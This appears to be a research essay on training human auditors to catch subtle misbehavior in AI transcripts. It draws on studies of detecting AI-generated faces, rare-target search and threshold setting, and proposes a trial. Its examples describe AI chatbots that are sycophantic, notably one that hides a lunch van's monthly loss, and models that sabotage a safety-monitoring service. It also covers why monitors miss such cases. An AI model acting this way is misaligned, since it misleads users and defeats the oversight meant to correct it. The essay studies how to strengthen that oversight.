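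| Participants | Fakes caught without training | Fakes caught with training | d' without training | d' with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ability | 31% | 51% | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Super-recognizers | 41% | 64% | 0.02 | 0.74 |

A negative d' means that people called real faces fake more often than they called fake faces fake. Training brought typical viewers up to chance, which is an improvement but not enough to make anyone a useful detector. Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces* gives false-alarm rates after training of 49% for typical viewers and 37% for super-recognizers, about the same as without training, so the trained viewers weren't simply more suspicious. However, the trained and untrained viewers were different people, and Gray and colleagues did not test whether the benefit lasted.

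They also describe two earlier attempts to teach people to spot morphed passport photos, which blend the faces of different people. Training helped when the photos had visible flaws, such as blurred hair and jawlines. When other researchers removed those flaws and taught subtler signs, such as unusually smooth skin, the training didn't help, apparently because people still couldn't see the signs they had been told about.

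Feedback alone may not be enough either. *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces* (Chen, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which people judged 128 faces and learned the right answer after each one. They did not improve as they went along, but those who had seen examples of typical flaws beforehand scored about ten percentage points higher. This fits the suspicion that auditors learn little from hearing that a long transcript was bad.

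Chen and colleagues' experiment also comes closest in this research to training people on obvious cases and testing them on subtle ones. They trained 237 people using StyleGAN3 faces with obvious flaws. One group read about three kinds of flaw and saw enlarged examples. Another group saw real faces alongside AI faces of the same race and gender, and a third group had both kinds of training. The tests included StyleGAN2 faces with no obvious flaws.

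One training session improved detection of StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 faces by roughly the same amount. Across the three groups, the share of StyleGAN2 fakes people caught rose from 36% to 59%, while the false-alarm rate rose from 36% to 41%, so d' rose from about zero to 0.45. For StyleGAN3 faces, d' rose from about 0.82 to 1.23. Chen and colleagues conclude that the skill did not carry over well because people remained much worse at detecting the StyleGAN2 faces, but people had also been much worse at detecting them before training.

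This is mildly encouraging for the use of exaggerated examples, but it is far from proof. Every group had some training, so practice on the test could have produced part of the gain. The d' values are also approximate because they come from group averages.

A second training session did not help further, and it seemed to harm the group that had trained only on flawed AI faces. Their accuracy on real faces fell from 59% to 54%, while accuracy hardly changed in the groups that had also seen real faces. Feedback in an auditing course should therefore also explain why each honest partner is acceptable.

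### Training overall impressions

Untrained people can do worse than chance at spotting AI faces because they notice real differences but misinterpret them. *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) found that people judged White AI faces to be human more often than real White faces. AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, well proportioned and attractive than real ones, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive. Many people take a regular, familiar-looking face as a sign of a real person and an odd one as a sign of AI.

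In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) used these six qualities to train 45 people. As they explain in *People can learn to spot AI faces*, participants rated about 100 faces on each quality, knowing which were AI-generated. Nobody told them whether AI faces tended to score higher or lower on each quality, so they had to discover for themselves, for example, that very symmetrical faces were more likely to be fake. Before and after the training, they tried to pick the AI face from sets of three new faces. Accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, where guessing would give 33%, and every participant improved.

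A separate control study ruled out practice on the test as the explanation. A Canadian team then repeated the training with new participants. MacLaurin reports in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* that their accuracy rose by nearly 30 per cent in less than an hour of training, and that they also became faster. All the AI faces came from StyleGAN3, and Dawel said in a statement from the Australian National University that "we need to find out whether that training generalises to other AI-generated faces."

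These studies don't show that impressions are much better cues than flaws, because they gave participants different amounts of training. Dawel and colleagues call training on flaws largely ineffective, but their own participants studied about 100 labeled faces in up to an hour or so, while those trained by Gray and colleagues had five minutes and 16 faces. A fair comparison would give both kinds of training the same time and the same test.

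Trainers can also explain what an impression means. In *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*, Seabrooke, Pattni and Highman tested a course called DISCERN-AI in four experiments with 661 people. According to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026), the course takes 15 to 20 minutes. It first corrects misleading impressions, such as the idea that well-proportioned faces are human. Then it teaches people useful signs that they overlook, and finally teaches them to ignore signs that don't help, such as smooth skin or a smile. Participants' performance rose from below chance to above it, with more hits and fewer false alarms.

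Auditors could use a similar course. For the lunch van, it would teach trainees to ignore warmth. Useful impressions might include how readily the chatbot accepts the user's view and whether it volunteers bad news. Trainers could draw some questions from Rehani and colleagues' sycophancy scale, but they would still have to check which ones separate bad replies from good ones.

Trainers can exaggerate impressions too, though this may mean making examples less distinctive. StyleGAN3 faces are closer to the average than real ones, like the anticaricatures described earlier, so a trainer would exaggerate that cue by making the AI faces even more ordinary. For a chatbot that quietly avoids disagreement, the equivalent might be an even blander reply with no flattery.

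### What happens when the models change

Most of these studies used one or two related face generators. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 pictures from each of five generators and found that their flaws differed greatly. The table shows how often four of the signs appeared in pictures from four of the generators.

| Sign | StyleGAN2 (2020) | StyleGAN3 (2021) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) |
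|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd number or shape of teeth | 1–20% | 20–50% | None | None |
| Mismatched earrings, among faces with earrings | Over 50% | Over 50% | 20–50% | None |
| Hair that merges with the skin | 20–50% | Over 50% | 20–50% | 1–20% |
| Overly perfect appearance | None | None | Over 50% | Over 50% |

Someone who had learned to check teeth and earrings would have found nothing in the GPT-5 pictures. Yet untrained people detected the GPT-5 and Stable Diffusion faces more easily than the StyleGAN ones, probably because many looked too polished. Newer fakes are not always harder to spot, but people may need to look for different signs. UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) similarly reports that earlier, less sophisticated systems shaped the visual rules many people use.

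Guo and colleagues then trained 524 people. One group watched a five-minute video about all five generators and answered ten practice questions. The other watched a video of one to three minutes about a single generator and answered five questions. Both groups received an explanation after each practice question, and everyone took a test on one generator. For people in the second group, it was the one they had studied. These are the average scores, before and after training, for judging one picture at a time:

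| Generator | General training | Training on that generator |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

Specific training produced larger gains than general training for four of the five generators, but the difference was statistically significant only for Stable Diffusion and GPT-5. General training made people worse at judging Stable Diffusion pictures. It also led people to call real photographs fake more often in three of the five conditions, perhaps because they were looking for flaws that other generators produce.

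An auditor usually knows which model is under review, so specific training is possible in principle. But a team about to audit a new model doesn't yet have a collection of its known misbehavior, and may have to use examples from the previous version or from model organisms. Guo and colleagues did not test people on pictures from a different generator than the one they had trained on, so their results don't show how much specific training helps after the model changes.

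People seem to remember the training fairly well. Five months later, 342 participants took the same test again without repeating the training, and none of the 20 comparisons showed a significant decline. They might have been helped by having seen those pictures before, but scores on new pictures followed a similar pattern. About a third of the original participants did not return, and they may have remembered less. Seabrooke and colleagues, using a shortened version of their course, also found above-chance performance after 20 days.

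Cues may go out of date before auditors forget them. A refresher whenever a company releases a substantially different model would be more useful than a yearly one. The team could start by testing its current cues on a few dozen labeled replies from the new model.

Overall impressions may last longer because they can come from how the systems work. An article in Scientific American explains that image generators learn patterns shared by many faces, so the faces they produce tend toward the average. This might remain true after the generators get better at rendering teeth and earrings. But impressions can change too, as the overly perfect appearance did in the samples from Guo and colleagues.

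The best protection for an auditing course may be to choose cues that are part of the misbehavior. If a company trains its chatbot to stop opening replies with "Oh, absolutely!", a trainee who relies on that phrase will miss the next sycophantic reply. The omitted loss should stay useful as a cue for longer, because a chatbot that clearly explains the loss is no longer hiding it to please the user. The cue may still become harder to find, for example if a later model mentions the loss in the middle of a long paragraph about menus. This option isn't available for detecting fake faces, because no feature of a portrait is fake in itself, the way an omission can be sycophantic in itself.

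### When a model feels wrong

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account, explains that automated tests generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI also had experts talk to each new model, and the company says some of them "had indicated that the model behavior 'felt' slightly off."

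OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that decision "the wrong call". It now says it will block a release because of qualitative signals even when other measurements look good.

This story supports taking impressions seriously, but it doesn't show that the testers recognized sycophancy. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The account also omits how many testers were uneasy and how often testers felt the same about updates that turned out to be fine, so this is a single correct warning with an unknown false-alarm rate. The newsletter Interconnects sympathizes with the testers, noting that it can be hard to tell what is off about a strange model and that relying on qualitative judgments feels risky.

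If an auditor reports only that a model felt wrong, a manager has little to weigh against good test results. Nobody can check the feeling, and another auditor may not share it. A named cue is much easier to defend, because the auditor can quote the passage or point out which calculation is missing.

Impressions and cues can work together if an impression prompts the auditor to look for a cue. Suppose an auditor feels that a new version of a chatbot is too agreeable. They could send the old and new versions the same 30 flawed business plans and count the replies that mention the main flaw. If the old version mentions it in 24 replies and the new one in 12, the auditor can report those numbers and include some of the replies. OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy in its release process at the time, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

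If the search finds nothing, the auditor should still report the impression and describe the search, because the right cue may not be on anyone's list yet. The team can also ask several auditors to rate a mixture of replies from both versions without knowing which is which. If the ratings for agreeableness differ consistently between versions, the report has evidence that doesn't depend on one person's impression, even if nobody can point to a particular sentence. Dawel and colleagues found that people could rate the six qualities of faces reliably even when they drew the wrong conclusions from them, so auditors might be able to rate replies reliably too.

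### A feedback note for the lunch van

The feedback could follow the format of the face studies. In its plan for DISCERN-AI, the University of Southampton proposed mixing real and AI faces, having people guess before they saw the answer, and devoting each block of practice to one feature. In the lunch van example, trainees could first flag or pass the reply, then write down the most important thing the user still needed to know. Highlighting the suspicious passage wouldn't work for the mildest reply, because the problem is a missing sentence.

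After a trainee has judged the exaggerated version at strength 4, the note might read:

> This reply is sycophantic. The cue is that the chatbot doesn't tell the user the van would lose money. By the user's own figures, 800 meals at a $3 margin bring in $2,400 a month, and the van's other costs are $6,000. We exaggerated the cue by having the chatbot call these finances excellent. A subtler reply might just leave out the loss. The cheerful tone isn't a cue, because the honest reply paired with this one is equally cheerful.

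And for the subtle version, at strength 1:

> This reply is sycophantic. The cue, as in the reply that called the finances excellent, is that the user doesn't learn that the van would lose $3,600 a month. We didn't exaggerate this example. The advice on permits and menus is sound, and no sentence is false. You can find the problem by working out the monthly profit from the user's message, then checking whether the reply mentions it.

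Both notes describe the cue in the same words, so trainees can see what a falsehood and an omission have in common. The first note also explains what the trainer changed. Without it, a trainee might expect sycophantic chatbots to praise bad finances openly and fail to flag the ones that don't.

The honest partner needs a note as well:

> This reply is acceptable. It is as friendly as the sycophantic version and gives most of the same tips, but it tells the user about the $3,600 loss.

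Before trainees do any arithmetic, the trainer could also ask them to quickly rate how readily the chatbot went along with the plan. Most would probably give the strength 4 reply a high rating and the strength 1 reply a much lower one. Comparing those ratings with the right answers would show them that their impression was right about the strength 4 reply but wrong about the strength 1 reply.

By the last two stages of the schedule, trainees should have to name the cue before they see the note. Otherwise they may come to depend on an explanation they won't have in a real audit.

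## Keeping auditors' thresholds and confidence accurate

After training, auditors may notice fainter signs of misbehavior than before but still make worse decisions, because they require too much or too little evidence before flagging a transcript. Exaggerated examples could cause either problem.

### One course, two possible mistakes

In the bell-curve model, suppose benign transcripts arouse an average suspicion of 0, subtle cases 1 and exaggerated cases 3, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A trainee who practices on equal numbers of exaggerated and benign cases makes the fewest mistakes with a threshold of 1.5, midway between the two averages. That threshold catches 93% of the exaggerated cases and produces false alarms on 7% of the benign ones. A trainee who practices on subtle and benign cases instead makes the fewest mistakes with a threshold of 0.5.

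Now give each of them 10,000 real transcripts, of which 100 are bad, all of them subtle.

| Threshold | Bad transcripts caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 31 of 100 (31%) | 661 of 9,900 (7%) | 31 ÷ (31 + 661) ≈ 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 69 of 100 (69%) | 3,055 of 9,900 (31%) | 69 ÷ (69 + 3,055) ≈ 2.2% |

Both auditors have a d' of 1 on these transcripts. The auditor with the higher threshold learned to expect blatant misbehavior and misses most of the misbehavior present. The other learned to expect misbehavior in half of the transcripts and wrongly flags about 3,000 of them.

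### Why faint cases can look innocent after blatant ones

People judge many things by comparison with whatever else they have seen lately. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, cite a long line of research on this, including a 1965 paper by the psychologist Allen Parducci. Parducci proposed that a person's rating of an item is a compromise between its place in the range and its rank. With equal weight on each, the calculation is:

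range value = (item − lowest item) ÷ (highest item − lowest item)

frequency value = share of the other items that are lower

rating = (range value + frequency value) ÷ 2

The mildest lunch-van reply has strength 1, and honest replies count as 0. A trainee who has just read two honest replies and two at strength 5 would give the mildest reply a range value of 1/5 and a frequency value of 2/4, which average to a rating of 0.35. An auditor who has just read four honest replies would give the same reply the highest possible rating, 1.

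The numbers are invented, and a real auditor remembers more than four replies. But this kind of contrast would explain why an auditor who has spent the morning reading flagrant flattery might pass a reply that only leaves out the loss. The contrast should matter less when auditors can check the answer, since the van loses $3,600 a month whatever they read beforehand. They have no comparable fact to check when they judge tone or whether a bug looks deliberate.

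The effect should also wear off as auditors read ordinary transcripts and forget the exaggerated ones. Their ratings of mild cases should then rise again, and may end up too high.

### What people do when bad cases become rare

Half of the replies in the sample schedule are sycophantic, which gives trainees plenty of practice but also leads them to expect misbehavior fifty times as often as it occurs in the example above. Expecting many bad cases lowers people's threshold for flagging one. In *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, Schneier (2010) quotes the summary of an experiment in which searchers raised more false alarms when 98% of simulated bags contained a target. A course with 50% bad cases should have a milder effect.

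Once auditors move from training to real work, they rarely see misbehavior. Psychologists have found that people react to such a drop in frequency in two opposite ways.

People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search artificial images of baggage. When the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one were stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large difference, while their sensitivity hardly changed. The true average may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the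 biggest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

Even experts miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. A test session differs from a clinic in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

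Auditors should also worry about missing kinds of misbehavior that are much rarer than misbehavior in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a search game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

People miss rare targets partly because they apply a strict threshold, but also because they stop searching sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of these misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

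Levari and colleagues found the opposite reaction, in which people widen a category as its members become rare. They asked 21 students to judge whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, was blue. For some students, blue dots became rarer after the first 200, and these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier rejected. In similar experiments, people still widened the category when they knew for certain that blue dots would become rarer, and when the researchers told them to be consistent and paid them for it.

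Another of their experiments is closer to auditing, because people read text and applied an ethical standard. They played members of a review board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed studies. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

So an auditor who reacts like the baggage searchers will miss more sabotage, and one who reacts like the review board will start flagging ordinary politeness.

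### What decides the direction

The answer seems to depend largely on feedback. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues repeated the dot task. Everyone did it twice, once being told after each dot whether they were right and once without being told. Half of the first 200 dots were blue, but only 10% of the next 400 were. Among the 51 people in the analysis, thresholds became stricter with feedback and looser without it. Sensitivity stayed about the same.

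Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who get no feedback notice that they keep answering "no", suspect that they are being too strict, and start answering "yes" more often. In their account, people who get feedback can see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they answer "yes" less often.

Feedback also has a lasting influence. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), 25 novices looked for abnormal blood cells, which made up half of the images at first and then 20%. They had trained with feedback on clear examples and then harder ones, but never on the most ambiguous cells, which is similar to training on exaggerated examples. When feedback continued into the main task, their thresholds became stricter as abnormal cells became rarer. Those who did this version first then did the task without feedback.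 They didn't notice that half of the cells were abnormal again, and their thresholds stayed strict.

According to the same article, people who get no feedback but already know that targets are rare tend to become strict, as the radiologists did. Widening is also less consistent in tasks with a clearer standard. Neither novices nor experts showed it in the experiments with blood cells.

Auditors normally get no feedback on live transcripts, because nobody knows which ones actually contain misbehavior. When auditors judge sycophancy by impression, the standard is vague, so those who don't know the base rate may gradually start flagging mere friendliness. When they are looking for claims that a log contradicts and know that such claims are rare, they are more likely to become too reluctant to flag them. These predictions come from tasks in which people made hundreds of decisions an hour, whereas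 an auditor may read only a few transcripts in that time.

### What misses and false accusations cost

Nobody can call a threshold too strict or too lax without comparing the costs of the two mistakes. In the bell-curve model, the best threshold is:

midpoint + ln(good cases per bad case × cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) ÷ d'

Here ln is the natural logarithm. In the example, the midpoint between benign and subtle cases is 0.5, there are 99 good transcripts for every bad one, and d' is 1.

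| One miss costs as much as | Best threshold | Subtle cases caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | 2.8 | 4% | 0.3% |
| 36 false alarms | 1.5 | 31% | 7% |
| 99 false alarms | 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 500 false alarms | −1.1 | 98% | 87% |

The threshold of 1.5 that a trainee might learn from exaggerated examples is therefore ideal if a miss is about 36 times as bad as a false alarm. But it would be luck if a course produced the right threshold for how bad misses and false alarms actually are.

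If a colleague only has to spend an hour rereading the transcript for each flag, 661 false alarms take about four months of full-time work and 3,055 take about a year and a half. A false accusation in a final report does more damage. It can delay a release or send engineers looking for a fault that isn't there, and it makes managers less likely to believe the next warning.

The harm from a miss varies even more. Missing one sycophantic reply about a lunch van might lose a user some savings, while missing the sabotage of a safety-monitoring service could let many later failures go unseen. In the last row of the table, where misses are that harmful and d' is only 1, auditors should flag nearly everything, so the company needs better evidence more than a better threshold.

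It makes sense to set a separate threshold for each decision. Auditors can ask for a second reading on weak evidence and still require strong evidence before they call a model a saboteur.

### How sure auditors should be

Auditors with a well-placed threshold can still misjudge how much to trust their own verdicts. The trainee who used a threshold of 1.5 was right 93% of the time on exaggerated and benign cases, but with the same threshold would be right only 62% of the time on an equal mixture of subtle and benign cases. If the trainee has never seen a subtle case, the course has given them no reason to lower their confidence.

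No study seems to have measured whether confidence from exaggerated examples carries over to unexaggerated ones. Josephs and colleagues found that amplifying the flaws in deepfakes made people more confident in their judgments, but they didn't measure confidence after removing the amplification.

Studies of fake faces and videos give mixed evidence on whether confident people are more accurate. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people each judged 20 portraits, half of them real and half from ChatGPT-4o or Imagen 3. Average accuracy was 85.2%. People who rated themselves more confident tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 among phone users and 0.27 among computer users.

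Kim and Kim asked for only one confidence rating, from 1 to 5, after the task. The ratings show who felt more confident, but not whether a 4 should mean 80% accuracy or 95%. The correlation between confidence and accuracy would be the same even if everyone overestimated their score by 15 points.

Two earlier studies are less reassuring. In a 2021 experiment by Köbis and colleagues, cited by Kim and Kim, people could not reliably detect deepfake videos, even with a financial incentive, and they overestimated their ability. Miller and colleagues studied AI faces that look more human than real ones and found that the people who made the most errors were the most confident. Perhaps confidence is a better guide when the fakes contain signs that people can interpret correctly, as most of the 2025 portraits apparently did. Subtle misbehavior may be more like the faces in Miller and colleagues' study.

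To find out whether auditors are overconfident, a trainer can have them give the probability that each transcript is bad, and then calculate the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the transcript is bad and 0 if it is good, and lower scores are better. If an auditor puts the chance of sabotage at 90% and the model turns out to be honest, the score for that case is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. An estimate of 60% would have scored 0.36. An auditor who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

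Overconfidence can therefore make an auditor's probabilities worse than useless. If the trainee above claims 93% certainty about every verdict but is right only 62% of the time, the average score is:

0.62 × (1 − 0.93)² + 0.38 × (0 − 0.93)² ≈ 0.33

(The outcome here is whether the verdict was right, which gives the same result.) Claiming 62% certainty instead would lower the score to 0.24 without changing any verdict.

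The auditor who tested the five Claude models for Treutlein and colleagues did well by this measure. The auditor's stated probabilities give a Brier score of about 0.10 at worst.

When bad cases are rare, trainers need to compare an auditor's Brier score with the score earned by guessing the base rate every time. If 1% of transcripts are bad, someone who reads none of them and gives each a 1% chance of being bad scores 0.0099, which looks excellent because 0 is a perfect score.

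The rarity of sabotage also affects how confident an auditor should sound about a flag. In the first table, 4.5% of the stricter auditor's flags were correct. An auditor who remembers being right 93% of the time in training could easily write "almost certainly sabotage" about a transcript that probably contains no sabotage.

### Remedies before live work begins

A designer can include benign cases that look suspicious, such as an honest assistant that makes a glaring mistake and reports it badly. If every good case in a course is spotless and every bad one is flagrant, trainees never have to decide where the threshold is. The evidence for adding suspicious-looking benign cases is indirect. In the face study by Chen and colleagues, extra training seemed to backfire only when it left out real faces, but those faces were ordinary, and nobody seems to have tested suspicious-looking ones. Trainees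 also need ordinary good cases, or they may come to treat oddity as a sign of innocence.

Telling auditors the real base rate is easy and has some effect. The article on blood cells describes an earlier experiment in which novices and experts became stricter at low base rates when the researchers stated the rate before each block. But people seem to respond differently to what they are told and what they experience, as *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) notes. Telling people that blue dots would become rarer didn't stop them from widening the category of "blue".

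Teaching auditors the base rate could even do harm if their course used only exaggerated cases. By the formula above, an auditor who expects misbehavior to be rare but still blatant would raise their threshold from 1.5 to about 3.0 and catch 2% of subtle cases. Trainers should therefore explain how rare and how subtle real cases are at the same time.

They should also give the rate for the transcripts that auditors will really read. As *How one block of trials influences the next* points out about medical images, disease is much more common among images that looked suspicious at an initial screening than among all images. Suppose software passes on 80% of bad transcripts and 5% of good ones. If 1% of all transcripts are bad, the share among those that reach a human is:

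0.8 × 1% ÷ (0.8 × 1% + 0.05 × 99%) ≈ 14%

With a threshold of 1.5, about 43% of the auditor's flags would then be correct, instead of 4.5%. This estimate optimistically assumes that the software and the auditor make unrelated mistakes. Even so, sorting could help far more than any adjustment to the threshold.

Ending with subtle cases, as a course with fading does, should reduce the contrast with blatant ones and show trainees how often they are wrong. The order also matters for thresholds, because people carry them from one block to the next, as they did with the blood cells. A designer who wants stricter auditors could make 20% of the transcripts in the final block bad and keep giving feedback. Using the true rate of 1% would be impractical, because trainees would have to read 500 transcripts to see five bad ones.

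### Reminders and tests during live work

Even a well-chosen threshold can drift over months of reading innocent transcripts. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms, as a looser threshold would.

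Airport screeners also seem to benefit from bursts of frequent targets. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, describes a test in which screeners searched five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many banned objects. They found a larger share of the objects in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. For auditors, a burst might be a block of 20 replies from the last stage of the course, perhaps once a week.

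An employer can also scatter known cases through the real work. Many countries require this at airports, where software adds an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a traveler's bag and the screener learns immediately afterwards that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with students who looked for a letter T among Ls. Planted items helped about as much as a burst. In a later experiment with two target letters, people found 74% of the real targets with planted items and 69% without.

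The benefit was specific to what the researchers planted. When students had to look for both T and O and all the planted items were Ts, they got no better at finding Os. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often. So a team that plants only sabotage shouldn't expect to catch more sycophancy. Planting exaggerated cases might also be a mistake, because it could draw auditors' attention to blatant signs and away from faint ones.

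False alarms barely changed in these experiments, but they were already very rare, since few people mistake an L for a T. Auditors would probably raise more false alarms. Planted items may also be no better than adding a second auditor. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that they did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

Planted items can also be used to measure auditors' accuracy, even if they don't improve detection. They are the only transcripts in live work with known answers, so a team that plants benign cases as well as misbehavior can track hit rates, false-alarm rates and Brier scores. An auditor who catches 14 of 20 planted cases has a hit rate of 70%, but the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85%. Results accumulate slowly, so a team would have to combine several months of them before concluding that someone's judgment had slipped.

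Some researchers have loosened people's thresholds with false feedback, for example by reporting some of their correct "no" answers as misses. In one mammography experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too lax. False feedback would be a poor choice for auditors anyway, because it can't teach them how much to trust their own judgment. Planted cases don't require this deception. The team can tell auditors in advance that some transcripts are tests, reveal each one after the verdict, and remove them all before counting the flags against the real model.

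## Testing whether the skill carries over to subtle cases

The missing trial would train auditors on exaggerated examples and then test them on subtle ones, and it would not be hard to run. The version below uses sycophantic replies like those about the lunch van, because an auditor can judge one in about two minutes and the right answer follows from arithmetic. A trial with transcripts of sabotage would take far longer.

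### Four ways to spend four hours

Researchers would randomly assign volunteers to four groups and train each group for four hours. One group would practice only on exaggerated chatbot replies (strength 5), one only on subtle replies (strength 1), and one on replies that fade from exaggerated to subtle, following the sample schedule. The fourth would read guidance about the cues without seeing any replies.

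The groups that practice also see an honest reply alongside each sycophantic one and get a feedback note after every judgment. To keep the hours equal, the fading group moves to the next stage after a set time instead of after passing blocks. The fourth group might finish reading the guidance in half an hour, and if it spent the rest of the three hours bored, the other courses would look more effective than they are. It therefore needs other work, such as working out whether various business plans make money and listing what an honest adviser would mention.

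Obvious replies are quicker to judge, so people who see only those may get through many more cases in the same amount of time. That is an advantage to an employer who pays by the hour, but researchers should record how many cases each person judges, because the extra practice might explain a good result.

Most comparisons between these groups can't show whether exaggeration helps, because any practice with feedback might beat written guidance or no training. If the group that saw only exaggerated cases did better on subtle ones than the guidance group, some of what they learned would have carried over. But the employer might still get better results by training people on subtle cases directly.

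The most important comparison is therefore between the fading group and the group that trains only on subtle cases. Both practice with feedback and finish on subtle replies, but under the sample schedule the fading group sees 30 subtle sycophantic replies, while the other group sees 60 at the same pace. If the fading group is still better at new subtle cases, the stronger replies must have taught it more than the subtle ones they replaced. The researchers should name this comparison as the main one before they collect data, because four groups make six pairs, and anyone who picks the pair with the best-looking result afterwards is likely to be reporting a fluke.

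With money for a fifth group, they could also test the random-order schedule.

### What to record

The main test takes place the next day. Auditors judge 120 new replies in random order, without feedback. Sixty are subtly sycophantic, and each of these has an honest counterpart among the other 60. All auditors know beforehand that half the replies are sycophantic. For each reply, they give the probability that it is sycophantic and then flag or pass it. When they flag a reply, they also write down what is wrong with it.

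The main outcome is d' on these 120 replies. To measure d' at other strengths, researchers can add a short block of replies at strengths 3 and 5 and their partners. This block has to come last, because seeing flagrant cases first might make the subtle ones look innocent. Some auditors will flag all 20 replies at strength 5, and a hit rate of 100% has no finite z-score. Researchers usually fix this by adding half a case to the number flagged and one case to the total, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21, or 98%. They adjust the false-alarm rate the same way.

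The flags also give each auditor's threshold, and the stated probabilities give a Brier score.

The written comments show whether auditors were right for the right reason. Someone who flags the mildest lunch-van reply because it is "too cheerful" has made a lucky guess. Two graders who don't know which group wrote a comment can compare it with the cue the designer recorded before the test.

Researchers should also time each judgment. A course might raise d' only because its trainees work more carefully, spending three minutes on a reply instead of two. That improvement could still be worth having, but an employer would want to know that each reply takes longer to judge.

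### How many auditors to recruit

Suppose untrained or conventionally trained auditors have a d' near 1, and the researchers want to detect a gain of 0.3. With a threshold midway between the curves, that gain would raise the hit rate from 69% to 74% and lower the false-alarm rate from 31% to 26%. On the main test, auditors would catch about three more sycophantic replies and flag about three fewer honest ones.

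Two things blur the comparison. Auditors differ in skill, and 120 replies measure each person's skill imprecisely. The imprecision, expressed as a variance, is roughly:

V = H(1 − H) ÷ (bad cases × h²) + F(1 − F) ÷ (good cases × f²)

H and F are the hit rate and false-alarm rate, and h and f are the heights of the standard bell curve at their z-scores. Here H is 0.69, F is 0.31 and both heights are 0.352, so:

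V = 2 × 0.213 ÷ (60 × 0.124) ≈ 0.057

For the differences in skill, assume that auditors' true d' values have a standard deviation of 0.4. Then:

auditors per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4² + V) ÷ 0.3² = 2 × 7.84 × 0.217 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 38

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.3 (its power). Four groups of 38 require 152 people, plus a few more to replace those who drop out.

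The spread of 0.4 is a guess, and the required group size depends heavily on it. If the true figure is 0.6, each group needs 73 people. Doubling the length of the test would reduce that by only about five per group, because most of the variation in scores comes from differences between people. A small pilot to measure the spread would therefore be worthwhile. The size of the gain matters even more, since detecting a gain of 0.15 instead of 0.3 takes four times as many people.

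The calculation also assumes that nobody cares about any replies except the 120 in the test. Suppose fading helps a great deal with business plans and hardly at all with essays, and the test happens to contain many business plans. Fading will look better than it is, and recruiting more auditors to read the same replies won't correct the error. If the results are to apply to subtle cases in general, researchers have to treat the test cases as a random sample too, which adds a second term:

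variance of the difference between groups = 2 × (0.4² + V) ÷ auditors per group + 2 × c² ÷ 60

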